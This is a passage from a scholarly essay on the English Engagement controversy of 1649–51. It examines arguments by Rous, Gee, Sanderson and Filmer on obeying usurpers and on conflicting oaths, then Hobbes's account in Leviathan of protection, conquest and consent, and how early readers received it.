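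The author also disputed Rous's history. He said that Claudius and Nero each had some claim through family or adoption, and that the Senate accepted them. Rome already had emperors, so the soldiers had changed the ruler but not the form of government. William the Conqueror and Henry VII began by force, but William later gained a title by an agreement with his new subjects, and Henry by a vote of Parliament. The author concluded that an agreement made after a conquest can give a title, but not the conquest alone.

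This answer is awkward because Henry VII's Parliament met on his summons, and if he was not yet king, it is hard to see how that summons could have made it a lawful Parliament. If an assembly called by a usurper can confirm his title, the Commonwealth could hope to repair its own title in the same way. The nation's signatures on the Engagement might even count as the missing agreement. The *Humble Proposals*, written by ministers and reprinted by Reformed Books Online, raised this danger, objecting that signing would be "as it were a ratifying consent of the people".

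Rous had said that ordinary people cannot judge titles and should therefore obey whoever governs. His critic accepted this for a quarrel between two branches of a royal family, but said that nobody had to compare pedigrees in 1649, because the new rulers did not claim any title. Since Rous's case for obedience depended on people not knowing who was in the right, they could refuse to obey a man in power who they knew was not.

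### Yielding to force without acknowledging a right

The author conceded that people may obey usurpers' lawful commands "in reference to their power", but not as an authority. A man who gives way to save himself does nothing wrong, but he does wrong if he treats the usurper's power as the legal authority of the kingdom, because that is a lie. The author said he would have submitted to the Rump if it had presented itself as a conqueror and asked for obedience on that basis. But it claimed to be the lawful authority of England, and anyone who obeyed on those terms would be affirming the claim, whatever he privately thought.

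He applied the distinction to Rous's ship. If some of the crew throw the master overboard and seize control, the other sailors should carry out their orders to save their own lives, and do what they can to have the mutineers punished on shore. If the mutineers insist that the others obey them as the rightful master, the sailors should refuse, even at the cost of their lives. If the ship is then lost, God and men will blame the mutineers who made the demand.

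This is a good answer to Rous, but a severe one. The sailors who refuse to say the words may drown others who have no opinion on the matter. The author held that no advantage justifies even the least evil, but many people think it permissible to lie to a murderer to save lives. They could reject his rule and still agree that the mate has acquired no right to command.

Smart (1978), in *Liberty and Authority*, a study of Presbyterian political thought, describes other replies from the same year. *A Religious Demurrer* denied that England would have no authority if people refused to obey the Rump. It argued that a lawful authority still existed, though somebody had "clapt [it] under hatches for a while", just as a woman whose husband is in prison is still married and may not take another. It also rejected outright the argument that a government earns people's allegiance by protecting them.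 A sequel compared the subject with a man held prisoner by thieves. He may ask one of them to protect him from the others, but he must not call the robbery just or help them rob anyone else. The comparison leaves open whether he owes his protector anything, but it shows that accepting protection is different from promising allegiance.

### Gee's dilemma

Edward Gee, the rector of Eccleston in Lancashire and the ablest of the Presbyterian critics, said that authority came from the consent of the people rather than from force. Historians generally credit him with *An exercitation concerning usurped powers*, though the Oxford Text Archive's record lists Richard Hollingworth as its author and Gee as a possible one. A contemporary collector dated his copy 18 December 1649, two weeks before the Act that required all men to sign the Engagement.

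Smart reconstructs Gee's theory from this work and three later ones. In this theory, all authority comes from God, who no longer appoints rulers directly but gives them authority through the consent of the people. A lawful ruler has "moral power", a right to command, and carries a sword because of that right, while a usurper has only the sword. Gee compared the people to a bride, whose consent gives her husband authority over her although she never held that authority herself. Like the bride, the people cannot withdraw their consent at will. Gee could therefore base government on consent without allowing the people of 1649 to abolish the monarchy.

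His case against the de facto writers amounts to a dilemma.

1. Either possession of power is enough by itself to oblige subjects, or it is not.
2. If it is enough, they must obey anyone who succeeds in seizing power, including a plundering tyrant and a rebel who overthrows the Commonwealth itself.
3. If it is not enough, and people owe obedience only to some of those who hold power, then something else must distinguish the rulers they should obey from those they should not.
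4. In that case the duty depends on this other thing, and the Commonwealth must show that it has it.

Gee put most of his effort into the second step. To accept possession as a title, he wrote, was to offer the state "as a common booty, and prize to all aspiring spirits". Every disloyal party would keep plotting, and private property would be no safer than the government. *The Grand Case of Conscience Stated* had already called Rous's doctrine "the greatest inlet to tyranny in the world" and argued that it undermined Parliament's own position. If people must obey whoever holds power, the men who refused to pay ship money, a tax that Charles I levied without Parliament's consent, had been wrong to resist. Parliament would also have had no grounds to punish those who had lent the king money and horses.

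Rous's best reply is to accept the last two steps. He defended obedience only to the lawful commands of a government that prevented confusion and provided some justice, so his argument never depended on bare possession. He can therefore say that nobody has to obey a gang that only plunders, or a tyrant's order to murder. He would have to admit that people should obey a successful rebel who governs tolerably well. But he could add that this gives nobody permission to rebel, since the rebel and his followers were bound to obey the old government until it fell.

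*The Exercitation Answered* (1650), an anonymous reply to Gee, makes the distinction this defence needs, between seizing power and the authority the seizer then exercises. Its author said that the seizure may be wicked, but the authority comes from God whoever holds it, and subjects who obey it are not approving of how the holder got it. Without the theology, the point is that people can have a reason to obey a government now even if nobody had a right to set it up.

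According to this reply, possession still matters, but only because replacing a government that keeps order usually means war. A subject has that reason to obey only while the alternative is war. Neither this reason nor Ascham's appeal to self-preservation supports a lasting promise to be true and faithful to a republic without a king.

Gee can also argue from incentives. If people are known to obey any winner, ambitious men have more to gain by trying to win. That is a real drawback, but his own rule has one too. The threat of refusal deters a usurper only if he expects most people to carry it out, and if he takes power anyway, their refusal prolongs the disorder. Gee and his critic each said the other's doctrine would lead to chaos, and which of them was right depends on how usurpers and subjects behave.

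Burgess thinks that Gee found a serious weakness. He treats Gee as the clearest spokesman for a case that many other opponents of the Engagement made, and cites another historian's view that nobody who defended the Commonwealth on principle could really answer him. He thinks later pamphleteers recognised the problem and tried "rather unsuccessfully" to avoid it. Nedham and Saunders only made themselves easier targets by claiming that possession itself gives title. Burgess believes that Hobbes was less exposed than Ascham, because Hobbes denied that tyranny was a separate kind of government and so accepted the conclusion that Gee thought absurd. Burgess seems right about Nedham, and about anyone who treated success as proof of God's approval. He is less clearly right about Rous's argument from confusion, which survives as a case for limited obedience.

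Burgess also warns against describing Ascham and Nedham as secular thinkers. Smart similarly says that the Commonwealth's defenders in general relied heavily on providence, though their emphasis on protecting life and property can look modern. John Dury, for example, argued that God had released people from their duty to the monarchy by removing it.

Gee answered the argument from providence by distinguishing what God allows from what God commands. Plagues and murders are part of providence too, and nobody concludes that God approves of murder. The Bible tells people what to do, and events may be a test of whether they will do it. *The Exercitation Answered* pointed to the best evidence on the other side, the book of Jeremiah, in which God gives Judah to Nebuchadnezzar, a foreign conqueror with no right to it, and orders its people to serve him. Calvin had said the lesson applied to any ruler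 who received a kingdom. On Gee's principles, however, the people of Judah had to obey because God had told them to through a prophet, and no prophet had spoken for the Rump.

Gee's theory doesn't show that the English had consented to the Stuarts. He argued that the Commonwealth plainly lacked consent, since a government that the people had set up would not need to make them sign anything. Yet he could not name an occasion when they had agreed to the monarchy. According to Smart, he thought this unnecessary because many landowners also hold estates whose origins nobody can trace, and long possession makes their title good if no wrong appears. This makes possession a source of title again. It is also hard to apply to the Norman Conquest and the battle that made Henry VII king, because everybody knew when they had happened. Gee would have to say that people had come to accept those dynasties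 over time, and defenders of a republic that lasted long enough could say the same.

### How much a subject could do for a usurper

The people who refused the Engagement disagreed about what else they should refuse. Adam Martindale, a Cheshire minister whom Smart quotes, found four opinions among them. The lawyer William Prynne would not even pay taxes. Some paid but would not use the government's courts. Others would do lawful things the government ordered, but not because it ordered them. The most accommodating thought they could even serve as justices of the peace, so long as they did not promise to be faithful. Smart concludes that the Rump was wrong to demand signatures, because the demand gave all these people something to oppose together.

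Gee held the third opinion. In the extracts that Reformed Books Online prints, he says that a subject may obey a usurper "materially, but not formally", which means doing what the usurper commands for some reason other than the command. If the usurper calls men out against a common enemy, they may fight, because they could have defended the country without being asked. They may pay his taxes as a ransom. They may sue in his courts, as a man may take back his stolen money from a second thief who has robbed the first. But they may not hold office under him, because a judge's sentence has no force unless he has authority to give it.

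Gee's rule about office undermines his rule about lawsuits. He allows a man to bring a case before a judge but forbids anyone to be the judge, so if everybody followed his advice there would be no courts. Rous had made this complaint against opponents who would not serve under the Commonwealth. If nobody may act for the government, he said, the people will have no justice and each man will take what he likes from his neighbour. Gee could reply that the usurpers had created the problem, but a creditor would still have no court in which to recover a debt.

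The royalist theologian Robert Sanderson set similar limits in his 1649 letter about Ascham's book. He said that he could comply with a usurper, or use the usurper's power for protection, as far as he could with a highway robber who had him at his mercy. A subject must not acknowledge the usurper's power as lawful, voluntarily strengthen it, damage the rightful ruler's claim, or put himself in a position where he could not help that ruler later. He must also have good reason to think that the ruler would consent if he knew all the circumstances.

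Ascham too had presumed that a just ruler would not want his people ruined for nothing. But he also permitted a final transfer of allegiance, which Sanderson's conditions rule out. Sanderson thought that Ascham had made self-preservation the measure of every duty. As a result, he said, nobody would suffer for a righteous cause, ambitious men would be encouraged, and a ruler who had lost his throne would need a miracle to recover it. He also predicted atheism, with each man making an idol of himself.

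Sir Robert Filmer, a royalist who derived the power of kings from the power of fathers, reached a similar position in his *Directions for Obedience* (1652). He allowed subjects to obey a usurper in whatever helped to preserve them, because their lawful ruler would want them safe and able to serve him when he returned, but he did not allow them to help destroy that ruler. On this reasoning, a subject who keeps the peace under the Commonwealth is still acting out of loyalty to the king. Ascham had treated self-preservation as a right that a man could choose not to use. Filmer's argument comes nearer to making it a duty, since the king has an interest in his subjects' survival, but they owe that duty to him, not to the government protecting them.

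Both positions depend on what the absent ruler wants, which is hard to know. He might prefer his subjects to withhold their taxes and bring the usurper down, even if they suffered for it. Sanderson's proviso about what the ruler would think if he knew everything partly answers this objection. But it leaves the subject to decide what the king would wish, and he can easily confuse that with what suits himself.

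### Conflicting oaths

This kind of compliance allowed a man to pay taxes and keep the peace, but it left open whether he could sign the Engagement after swearing allegiance to Charles and his heirs. Edward Vallance, in *Oaths, Casuistry, and Equivocation* (2001), argues that the controversy was mainly about this question, and that historians have paid too much attention to theories of de facto power.

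The pamphlets give him a good deal of support. Rous had said that the promise to preserve the king's person lapsed when nobody could keep it. *The Grand Case of Conscience Stated* replied that a man breaks his promise if he makes it impossible to keep. A wife who has vowed to be faithful while her husband lives does not keep her vow by killing him, and a tenant cannot end his lease by pulling down the house. This is a strong reply to the men who had the king executed, but it does not apply to an ordinary subject who had no part in his death. The author thought such a man was still bound by the Covenant's promise to protect the king's rights, including his heirs' right to succeed. He also rejected Rous's reading of "successors" in the Oath of Allegiance. A successor takes over the same office, he said, and nobody would call the soldiers' spokesmen their general's successors if they deposed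 him and ran the army as they pleased.

*The Exercitation Answered* argued that an oath cannot cancel an earlier duty. God requires people to obey some government, and they had this duty before they swore to obey a particular one. An oath to a government that no longer exists therefore cannot forbid them to obey its replacement. Nor can a man in England obey a sovereign who is in Venice and has no power to command him. Gee had admitted that an oath becomes void if the thing sworn turns out by its nature to be against the public good. *The Exercitation Answered* replied that refusing to obey a government that was keeping the courts open was against the public good in just this way.

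The argument works only if God required people to obey the Rump as their government, which Gee denied. Vallance is right that oaths were what troubled many people's consciences, but no one could settle whether the old oaths were still binding without first deciding whether de facto power, without title, gave a government a claim to obedience.

His most striking evidence is that some Anglican clergy who opposed subscription in print allowed it in private. Sanderson, for example, held in a private opinion, printed after his death, that a man could sign the Engagement if he understood its words in their weakest sense, as a promise to live quietly under those who actually held power. He had already dealt with Parliament's ban on the Book of Common Prayer in a similar way. After soldiers tore up his copy and a friendly MP warned him that he might lose his parish, he rewrote the service using the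 old words in a new order. He wanted it, he explained in a letter that Reformed Books Online reprints, to "appear not to be, and yet to be the very same".

This way of signing was open to Presbyterians too, but many would not take it. The *Humble Proposals*, written by ministers, complained that some people had signed only to protect their estates and did not consider themselves bound. Smart finds that few royalists seriously hesitated, while Presbyterians who refused lost parishes and university posts. Martindale signed and then told his congregation that he was sorry. A minister in Essex went back and rubbed out his name. In *The Old Protestant* (1650), William Russell warned the government that it could least trust the promises of the men who signed most readily despite their earlier oaths.

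## Hobbes in 1651: when protection creates a duty to obey

Thomas Hobbes argued that a promise given under pressure was binding, though some of the people who had signed the Engagement to save their estates thought it was not. Hobbes, a philosopher in his sixties who had lived in Paris since 1640, published *Leviathan* in London in the spring of 1651. In its closing section, "A Review, and Conclusion" (Standard Ebooks edition), he said he could tell from "divers English books lately printed" that people still did not know when a subject comes to owe obedience to a conqueror. He said he had written the whole work to set out "the mutual relation between protection and obedience".

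Hobbes differed from Rous, Ascham and Nedham in making the duty to obey depend on a promise. In his account, a conqueror who spares people and protects them gives them a reason to promise obedience. They owe it only once they have promised, and only as long as he can protect them. Hobbes therefore had to show that people need a government, that a promise made out of fear is binding, that the conquered do make such a promise, and that their earlier promises to the old ruler no longer bind them.

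### Life without a common power

Chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery" (Standard Ebooks edition), describes how people would live if nobody had enough power to keep them all in order. Hobbes assumed they would be roughly equal, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. When two people want something that only one can have, each will try to destroy or subdue the other. Hobbes called this first cause of conflict competition. The second is diffidence, meaning distrust. A farmer who has planted a good field can expect others to band together and take it, so it is safest for him to overpower them first, and they can reason the same way about him. Some people also enjoy conquest for its own sake, which forces others who would be happy with what they have to increase their own power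 to survive. The third cause is glory, which leads people to fight over insults.

Hobbes called this condition war, even when nobody is fighting. He defined war as any period in which everybody knows that others are willing to fight, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. While it lasts, nobody farms, builds or trades, because nobody can expect to keep the results, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". For evidence, he asked his readers why they armed themselves for a journey and locked their chests at home, even with laws and officers to protect them. He also pointed to how people who had once lived under a peaceful government behaved in a civil war.

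The last example fits his argument less well than it seems. In England's civil war the king and Parliament both raised taxes and kept armies, and Ascham had written for people caught between two organised powers, not for people with no government. A royalist could accept everything in chapter 13 and still conclude that England needed Charles II, because the chapter, like Rous's ship, shows why people need some government but not which one.

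Hobbes held that "where there is no common power, there is no law", and that without law there is no injustice and no property. People have only what they can get and keep. If so, a man cannot have title to rule a country simply by descent, before anyone has the power to enforce rules of inheritance. Hobbes therefore had to base a ruler's right on something people could do without a government already in place, and he based it on their promises.

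### Promises made from fear

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, "Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts" (Standard Ebooks edition), Hobbes distinguished a right from a law. The right of nature is each person's liberty to use his own power to preserve his life as he thinks best. A law of nature is a rule, found by reasoning, that forbids him to destroy his life or the means of preserving it. Since everyone starts with a right to everything, even to one another's bodies, nobody is safe. It is therefore rational for people to seek peace where they can hope to get it, and to give up their right to all things if others will do the same. Giving up a right means no longer hindering others from using theirs. Once a man has given up a right by a voluntary sign, he is obliged not to go back on it.

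Hobbes defined a covenant as an agreement in which one party trusts another to perform later. If neither side has performed yet and there is no common power over them, the covenant is void once either reasonably suspects the other, because whoever performs first puts himself at the other's mercy. But a promise of ransom is binding, because the prisoner has already received his life in exchange. Hobbes concluded that prisoners of war whom the enemy trusts to pay their ransom must pay it, and that a weak prince who makes a bad peace out of fear must keep it. Even a man who promises money to a thief must pay, until the civil law releases him.

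Hobbes reasoned that a man may lawfully promise from fear whatever he may lawfully do without an obligation, and that a lawful promise binds. Fear can cancel the promise only if it is caused by something that happens afterward, because a danger that did not stop a man from promising cannot excuse him from performing. Locke later rejected this doctrine. Most people think that a thief who demands a promise wrongs his victim and so cannot gain a right from it. Hobbes could not say this about life without a common power, because he held that nothing there is unjust.

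Two other rules in the chapter bear on the Engagement. A promise not to defend oneself against force is always void, because people give up rights only for some good to themselves, and letting someone kill them brings them none. Hobbes also wrote that "A former covenant makes void a later", since a man who has given his right to one person today no longer has it to give to another tomorrow. This second rule gave royalists a strong argument, because if the English had promised obedience to Charles I and his heirs, they had no obedience left to promise the Commonwealth. To defend the new promise, Hobbes had to show that the old one had ended.

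Hobbes dealt with the sworn oaths briefly. An oath calls on God to punish the swearer if he breaks his word, but it "adds nothing to the obligation", because a lawful promise binds without an oath and an unlawful one does not bind at all. The Oath of Allegiance and the Covenant, over which pamphleteers had argued for two years, could therefore bind a man only as long as he had the underlying duty to obey. Hobbes also held that nobody can covenant with God except through someone who has received a revelation or who governs in God's name, so a believer could not argue that he was still bound because he had made his promise to God as well as to men.

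### Submission to a conqueror

Hobbes recognised two ways of founding a state. In a commonwealth by institution, people agree with one another to obey a sovereign, either a man or an assembly, who promises them nothing. In Jonathan Bennett's modern-English edition of *Leviathan* (2007), each person gives up the right to govern himself on condition that the others do the same, and accepts whatever the sovereign does as his own act.

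The other kind is a commonwealth by acquisition (chapter 20, "Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical," in the Standard Ebooks edition). It forms when people who fear death or imprisonment submit to the man who has their lives in his power. Hobbes thought it differed from a commonwealth by institution only in whom people fear. People who choose a sovereign do so because they fear one another, while the conquered submit to the man they fear. Both act from fear, so if fear made promises void, nobody in any commonwealth would have a duty to obey.

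Hobbes's argument ignores who caused the fear, which is the difference that matters most to a victim. People who institute a sovereign want him to remove a danger he did not create, but a conqueror obtains a promise of obedience by threatening those who refuse. Someone could accept that promises made from fear are often binding, such as a sick man's promise to pay a surgeon, and still deny that a promise binds when it is made to the person who caused the fear.

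For Hobbes, a conquered man owes obedience because of "his own covenant", not because he has lost. Nedham had added extracts from Hobbes's earlier work to his second edition, but Hobbes did not share his view that force alone gives a right to rule. A captive kept in chains has promised nothing, so he may break out, and even kill his master, without injustice. He has a duty to obey only when he promises not to run away or use violence, and his master trusts him with his bodily freedom. A soldier who asks for quarter is not yet bound, because the victor has only put off deciding what to do with him. Ascham had defended a final change of allegiance by pointing out that even brave soldiers ask for quarter, but on Hobbes's account a request for quarter lacks the exchange of obedience for life and liberty that creates the duty.

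Hobbes therefore agreed with Edward Gee that a ruler's authority depends on consent. Gee had used this principle against the Commonwealth because he thought the English had not consented to its rule. But almost every defeated people gives what Hobbes counted as consent, so his requirement excludes hardly any government that has completed its conquest. He set an equally low standard for consent within families. If a mother abandons her infant, it owes obedience to whoever finds and feeds it, because every man "is supposed to promise obedience" to a person who has the power to save or destroy him. An infant cannot promise anything, and passages like this one have led interpreters to disagree about whether Hobbes was a de facto theorist.

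Once the conquered have submitted, their sovereign has the same rights as one whom people chose. He cannot forfeit his power, and no subject can accuse him of injury. In chapter 18, Hobbes gave as one reason that a chosen sovereign makes no agreement with his subjects and so cannot break one. This reason is harder to apply to a conqueror, who receives the promise himself and gives life and liberty in return. If he takes back the liberty, the bargain would seem to be void. Hobbes answered that a subject whose master puts him in chains cannot complain of injury, because he has authorised whatever the master does, though the subject may still escape if he can.

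### When the duty to the old ruler ends

Chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects* in the Standard Ebooks edition, explains when an earlier promise to obey stops binding a subject. Hobbes starts from the principle that there is "no obligation on any man, which ariseth not from some act of his own". He infers what a man agreed to when he submitted from the man's words or from his purpose, which was peace at home and defence against enemies. A subject cannot have promised to kill himself or to go without food, so he may refuse if the sovereign orders him to. His duty likewise lasts "as long, and no longer, than the power lasteth" by which the sovereign can protect him, because no promise can take away people's right to protect themselves when nobody else can.

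This is a better argument than Ascham's. Ascham had inferred from the way kings treat their treaties that public oaths lapse when a ruler loses possession, while Hobbes derived the limit from the reason anyone has for accepting a government. But the difficulty about the Oath of Allegiance remains, because Parliament had designed it for the moment when a king's enemies were winning. Hobbes would have to say that no oath can bind subjects to a king who has already lost.

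A king who can no longer protect his subjects does not necessarily lose his right to rule. In chapter 29 of Toronto Metropolitan University's *Of Common-Wealth*, Hobbes said that a commonwealth dissolves when the enemy wins a final victory and its own forces no longer keep the field. Everyone may then protect himself as he sees fit. Hobbes wrote that nobody else's act can extinguish a monarch's right, but it can end his subjects' obligation. Charles II could therefore be the rightful king of England while nobody there owed him obedience. Hobbes thus avoided telling his fellow exiles that their king had no right, though a right that puts nobody under a duty is not authority. Presumably, keeping the right means that the king can regain sovereignty if his army returns, since Hobbes added that an assembly's sovereignty ends with its power and cannot return.

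Hobbes held that a king's capture does not by itself release his subjects. If the king has not submitted, they must go on obeying the magistrates he appointed, who govern in his name. Charles I was a prisoner in the autumn of 1648, so Hobbes's rule gave no support to the men who purged Parliament and put him on trial. In chapter 27, Hobbes said that when sovereign power ceases everyone may protect himself, except those who helped to remove the power that protected them. Ascham had made a similar exception for people who help to start a war. Taken strictly, Hobbes's exception would cover the leaders of the Commonwealth and many of the soldiers who had fought for them.

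Chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative* (Standard Ebooks), sets a broad standard for what a sovereign must do to count as protecting people. The sovereign must secure the people's safety, which for Hobbes included both "a bare preservation" and the other "contentments of life" that people can earn by lawful work without harming the commonwealth. The sovereign should give the poor the same justice as the rich, provide for people who cannot work, and make only laws that people need and can understand. Hobbes described taxes as the wages of those who hold the public sword to defend everyone else. Since life is equally dear to rich and poor, he thought it fairer to tax what people consume than what they own.

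If subjects could hold the sovereign to this standard, they might stop obeying him over an unfair tax. Hobbes prevented that by making the sovereign answer to God alone for the people's safety. A sovereign who neglects the poor breaks the law of nature but does not release subjects from their duty to obey. The release in chapter 21 must therefore depend on a narrower kind of protection, whose limits Hobbes left vague. Chapter 14 says that people give up rights to secure their lives and the means of preserving life so "as not to be weary of it", which seems to mean more than survival but less than contentment.

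### When a conquered person becomes a subject

In the Review and Conclusion, Hobbes applied these principles to people in a defeated country. He first added a law of nature requiring every man to do what he can "to protect in war the authority by which he is himself protected" in peacetime. He argued that a man who claims a right to preserve his own body contradicts himself if he also claims a right to destroy the person whose strength preserves it. Hobbes thought this law followed from those he had already given, but that the times made it worth repeating.

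The contradiction is less plain than Hobbes thought. A man can want both to stay alive and to exchange his protector for another who would protect him equally well. Even if he may not destroy his protector, it does not follow that he must fight for him. Hobbes had been more lenient in chapter 21, where a man called up as a soldier could send a substitute, timid men could expect some allowance, and the duty to fight extended to everyone only when the country needed all who could bear arms. The added law still makes a great difference to someone who has changed rulers. Ascham had let people pay an occupier but, with two exceptions, not fight for him. Under Hobbes's law, a civilian who has submitted to a new power may have to fight for it against the king he used to obey.

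Hobbes then defined conquest as the acquisition, by victory, of a right over people. The victor acquires this right when they promise obedience in return for life and liberty, so a man who dies in battle or is held in chains has been defeated but not conquered. Hobbes said that the Romans called a province "pacified" only when its people had promised to do as Rome commanded.

Hobbes held that a person becomes a subject when he has the liberty to submit and gives his consent, in words or by some other sufficient sign. An ordinary subject gains this liberty when his means of life are "within the guards and garrisons of the enemy", because he then lives under the enemy's protection and pays for it. It was accepted everywhere that people in an occupied district could pay the occupier's levies. Hobbes inferred that they could also submit completely, since submission was only another way of assisting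 the enemy. He added that those who submit give the enemy part of their estates, while those who refuse lose everything to him.

Ascham had used much the same calculation to justify paying taxes, and it works for taxes. But a subject who submits also gives the new ruler his obedience and, under the added law, his service in war. A king might well prefer that his followers lose their farms rather than join the army against him.

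Rous and Ascham had given people little more than permission to submit. Hobbes also said that a man in this position may submit "if he will". But once he submits, he must be a true subject, because "a contract lawfully made, cannot lawfully be broken". He cannot excuse himself later by saying he submitted out of fear. In chapter 29, Hobbes had called that excuse a fraudulent pretence and said that a man who has found protection must "protect his Protection as long as he is able".

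Hobbes also advised the victors to ask people for future obedience, but not for approval of how they had gained power, because hardly any state began in a way that people could justify in good conscience. He thought that if the right of English kings had depended on the goodness of William the Conqueror's cause, perhaps no subject anywhere would now owe obedience. He also argued that rulers who justify the war that brought them to power justify every later rebellion that succeeds. Gee had made the same charge against the doctrine of obeying whoever wins, warning that it would encourage ambitious men. Both dangers are real, since a rebel may believe that his cause is just or that nobody will ask about it once he has won.

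Unlike the councillors' first promise, the Engagement of 1650 did not require approval of past acts, and it was close to what Hobbes recommended. On his principles, the ministers of the *Humble Proposals* could promise to obey the Commonwealth while believing that it had begun in a crime, and could promise to obey a later power once the Commonwealth could no longer protect them.

### Six cases

The table applies Hobbes's rules to people whose old ruler is losing, or has lost, a war.

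| Situation | May the person submit? | Is the person bound to the new power? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian inside enemy lines | Yes | Only after consenting, in words or by another clear sign | The enemy controls the civilian's means of life, and the old ruler no longer protects them |
| A soldier whose army still keeps the field | No, as long as the army can support him | No | He took on a second obligation by becoming a soldier, and he still has the protection that goes with it |
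| A prisoner in chains | Yes, if the captor offers life and liberty | No | The captor has not trusted the prisoner with liberty, so there is no covenant |
| Someone living openly under the new power | Yes | Yes, even without a spoken promise | Living openly under its protection is a tacit promise |
| Someone living there secretly | Yes, by coming forward | No | The person has given no sign of consent and remains an enemy, whom the new power may kill |
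| Someone abroad | Yes, on returning | Not until returning and submitting | The victor does not have the person in his power |

The soldier's case applied to real men in 1651. When *Leviathan* came out, Charles II still had an army in Scotland, which Cromwell destroyed at Worcester that September. On Hobbes's account, a man serving in it had no liberty to submit until then, though a civilian in London had been free to do so for two years. Hobbes wrote the book abroad. He returned to England the following winter, and by his own rule he became a subject of the Commonwealth when he submitted to it.

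The civilian inside enemy lines may become the person living openly within a few weeks. The garrison's arrival gives him the liberty to submit, and he tacitly does so by carrying on with his life under its protection. But in Hobbes's example, the government had never asked the man for a promise, perhaps because he had too little power to matter. The ministers of the *Humble Proposals* lived openly and offered to keep the peace, but refused the promise that the government wanted. Hobbes said in chapter 18 that anyone who rejects the majority's choice of sovereign must either submit or remain in a condition of war, in which anyone may kill him without injustice. By that standard, ministers who refused to submit at all would be enemies of the Commonwealth.

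Nedham had left it unclear why people who lost protection by refusing to submit should still obey. Hobbes accepted that they had no duty to obey. A person who lives secretly under a conqueror commits no injustice by acting against him, and the conqueror commits none by executing that person as a spy, because the two are at war. The Commonwealth was milder than this, and went on prosecuting crimes against people who had not signed the Engagement. Hobbes's position is consistent, but it means that people who will not submit can only leave, hide or fight. Many people who live openly under a conqueror will have consented only because those alternatives are so bad.

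### Who decides that protection has failed

Each case assumes that people know whether the old ruler can still protect them, but during a war they may disagree about this. Chapter 18 seems to leave the decision to the sovereign, because Hobbes argued there that whoever has a right to an end has a right to the means, so the sovereign must judge what peace and defence require. But a sovereign who is losing a war has a reason to say that he can still protect his people. If his word settles the matter, their duty lasts as long as he claims he can protect them, which defeats the purpose of the release in chapter 21. The conqueror cannot decide either, because he becomes sovereign only if people are free to submit to him, which is the question in dispute.

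The alternative is that each subject decides whether the sovereign still protects him, and much of what Hobbes wrote supports this. He said that "The end of obedience is protection", and that a man's obedience follows protection "wheresoever a man seeth it". In chapter 29 he wrote that after a final defeat each person protects himself as "his own discretion" suggests. Yet in the same chapter he listed, among the poisonous doctrines that destroy a commonwealth, the belief that every private man is the judge of good and evil actions. He feared that people who held this belief would debate the sovereign's commands and then obey or disobey as they thought fit, and subjects who may judge whether they are still protected can do much the same.

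Hobbes had made a similar point against subjects who accuse their sovereign of breaking an agreement. He wrote in chapter 18 (Standard Ebooks text) that if some subjects say the sovereign broke it and others deny it, there is "no judge to decide the controversy", and they are back to fighting. His objection applies just as well to a dispute about whether the sovereign can still protect them.

Sheridan (2011), in *Resisting the Scaffold*, argues that Hobbes let people judge threats to their own safety, in strictly limited circumstances, but not the overall security of the state. This explains why a condemned man may resist his executioners while his neighbours may not help him. It also fits Hobbes's view that rebels who expect a death sentence may band together to defend their lives, but lose that excuse if the sovereign offers them a pardon. The distinction is harder to apply when a country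 is passing from one ruler to another. A farmer in Kent who wants to know whether the king can still protect him has to consider where the king's army is and whether it can come back, which means judging the security of the state.

Hobbes's best defence is that anyone can see most of the facts that determine whether they are released from the duty to obey. A farmer knows whose soldiers are in the market town, a soldier knows whether his army still feeds him, and a prisoner knows whether he is in chains. On this view, the duty ends when protection ends, whatever anyone believes. People must judge for themselves whether that has happened, and they do so at their own risk, because a sovereign who survives can punish those who deserted him too early.

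Tying the duty to obey to protection works well enough once a garrison has settled in. It helps much less in the weeks before, when a government's power to protect people depends partly on whether they expect it to last. Suppose a besieged town can hold out as long as most of its militia stay on the walls, but each man suspects that the others are about to slip away and that the enemy will kill whoever is left. If enough of them act on this fear, the town falls, ending a duty to obey that would have continued if they had stayed. The first man to leave deserts a government that can still protect him and the last leaves one that cannot, though the two may be equally frightened, have equally good reasons, and differ only in how many others have already gone.

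The law that Hobbes added in his conclusion requires every one of these men to stay and defend their protector in war as far as he can. But Hobbes also held that nobody can give up the right to save his own life when nobody else can protect it, and a man who thinks the wall is about to fall will appeal to that right. If the sovereign decides when that right applies, it is of no use to the men on the wall, but if each man decides for himself, the added law gives the town little security.

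## Does Hobbes's duty rest on consent or on protection? Critics and interpreters

Hobbes said that a conquered man owes obedience because he has promised it. But he also counted living openly under a conqueror's protection as a promise, and most people in a conquered country live openly. Readers have disagreed since 1651 about whether, for Hobbes, a subject has a duty to obey a government because it protects him or only because he has submitted to it.

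The answer determines how far Hobbes differed from Nedham, who thought that force gives a right to govern. If nearly everyone in a conquered country counts as having consented, its new government can claim their obedience almost as soon as it could on Nedham's theory.

### The first readers

Early readers disagreed about which side Hobbes was on. Parkin (2007), in the chapter *Leviathan (1651–1654)*, quotes many of their letters. In May 1651 an informant in Oxford reported that Hobbes "seems to favour the present Government". William Rand, an English republican in Amsterdam, thought the book expressed the views of a man "passionately addicted to the royall interest", though he also thought Hobbes was coming over to Parliament. Hobbes gave a handwritten copy to Charles II, his former mathematics pupil, but in December 1651 the exiled court shut him out and he left for London. Sir Edward Nicholas,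 one of the king's advisers, complained that people there made much of Hobbes for justifying "the reasonableness and righteousness of their arms and actions". Nicholas was wrong about the book, because in it Hobbes advised victors not to ask anyone to approve of how they had won.

Edward Hyde, the royalist statesman who later became Earl of Clarendon, thought Hobbes's argument was self-serving. When Hobbes visited him in Paris in April 1651, Hyde asked why he would publish such doctrine, and Hobbes replied, half in jest, "The truth is, I have a mind to go home." In an attack on *Leviathan* printed in 1676, Clarendon treated its closing section as an appeal to Cromwell from an exile who wanted to return. He also thought the theory undermined political obligation altogether, since it let subjects leave a king who could no longer protect them. The royalist bishop John Bramhall called this "dog's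 play", meaning that Hobbes always took the side of the stronger. *Theory in Practice* (2000) quotes Bramhall's joke that Hobbes seemed to have taken his sovereign "for better" but not "for worse".

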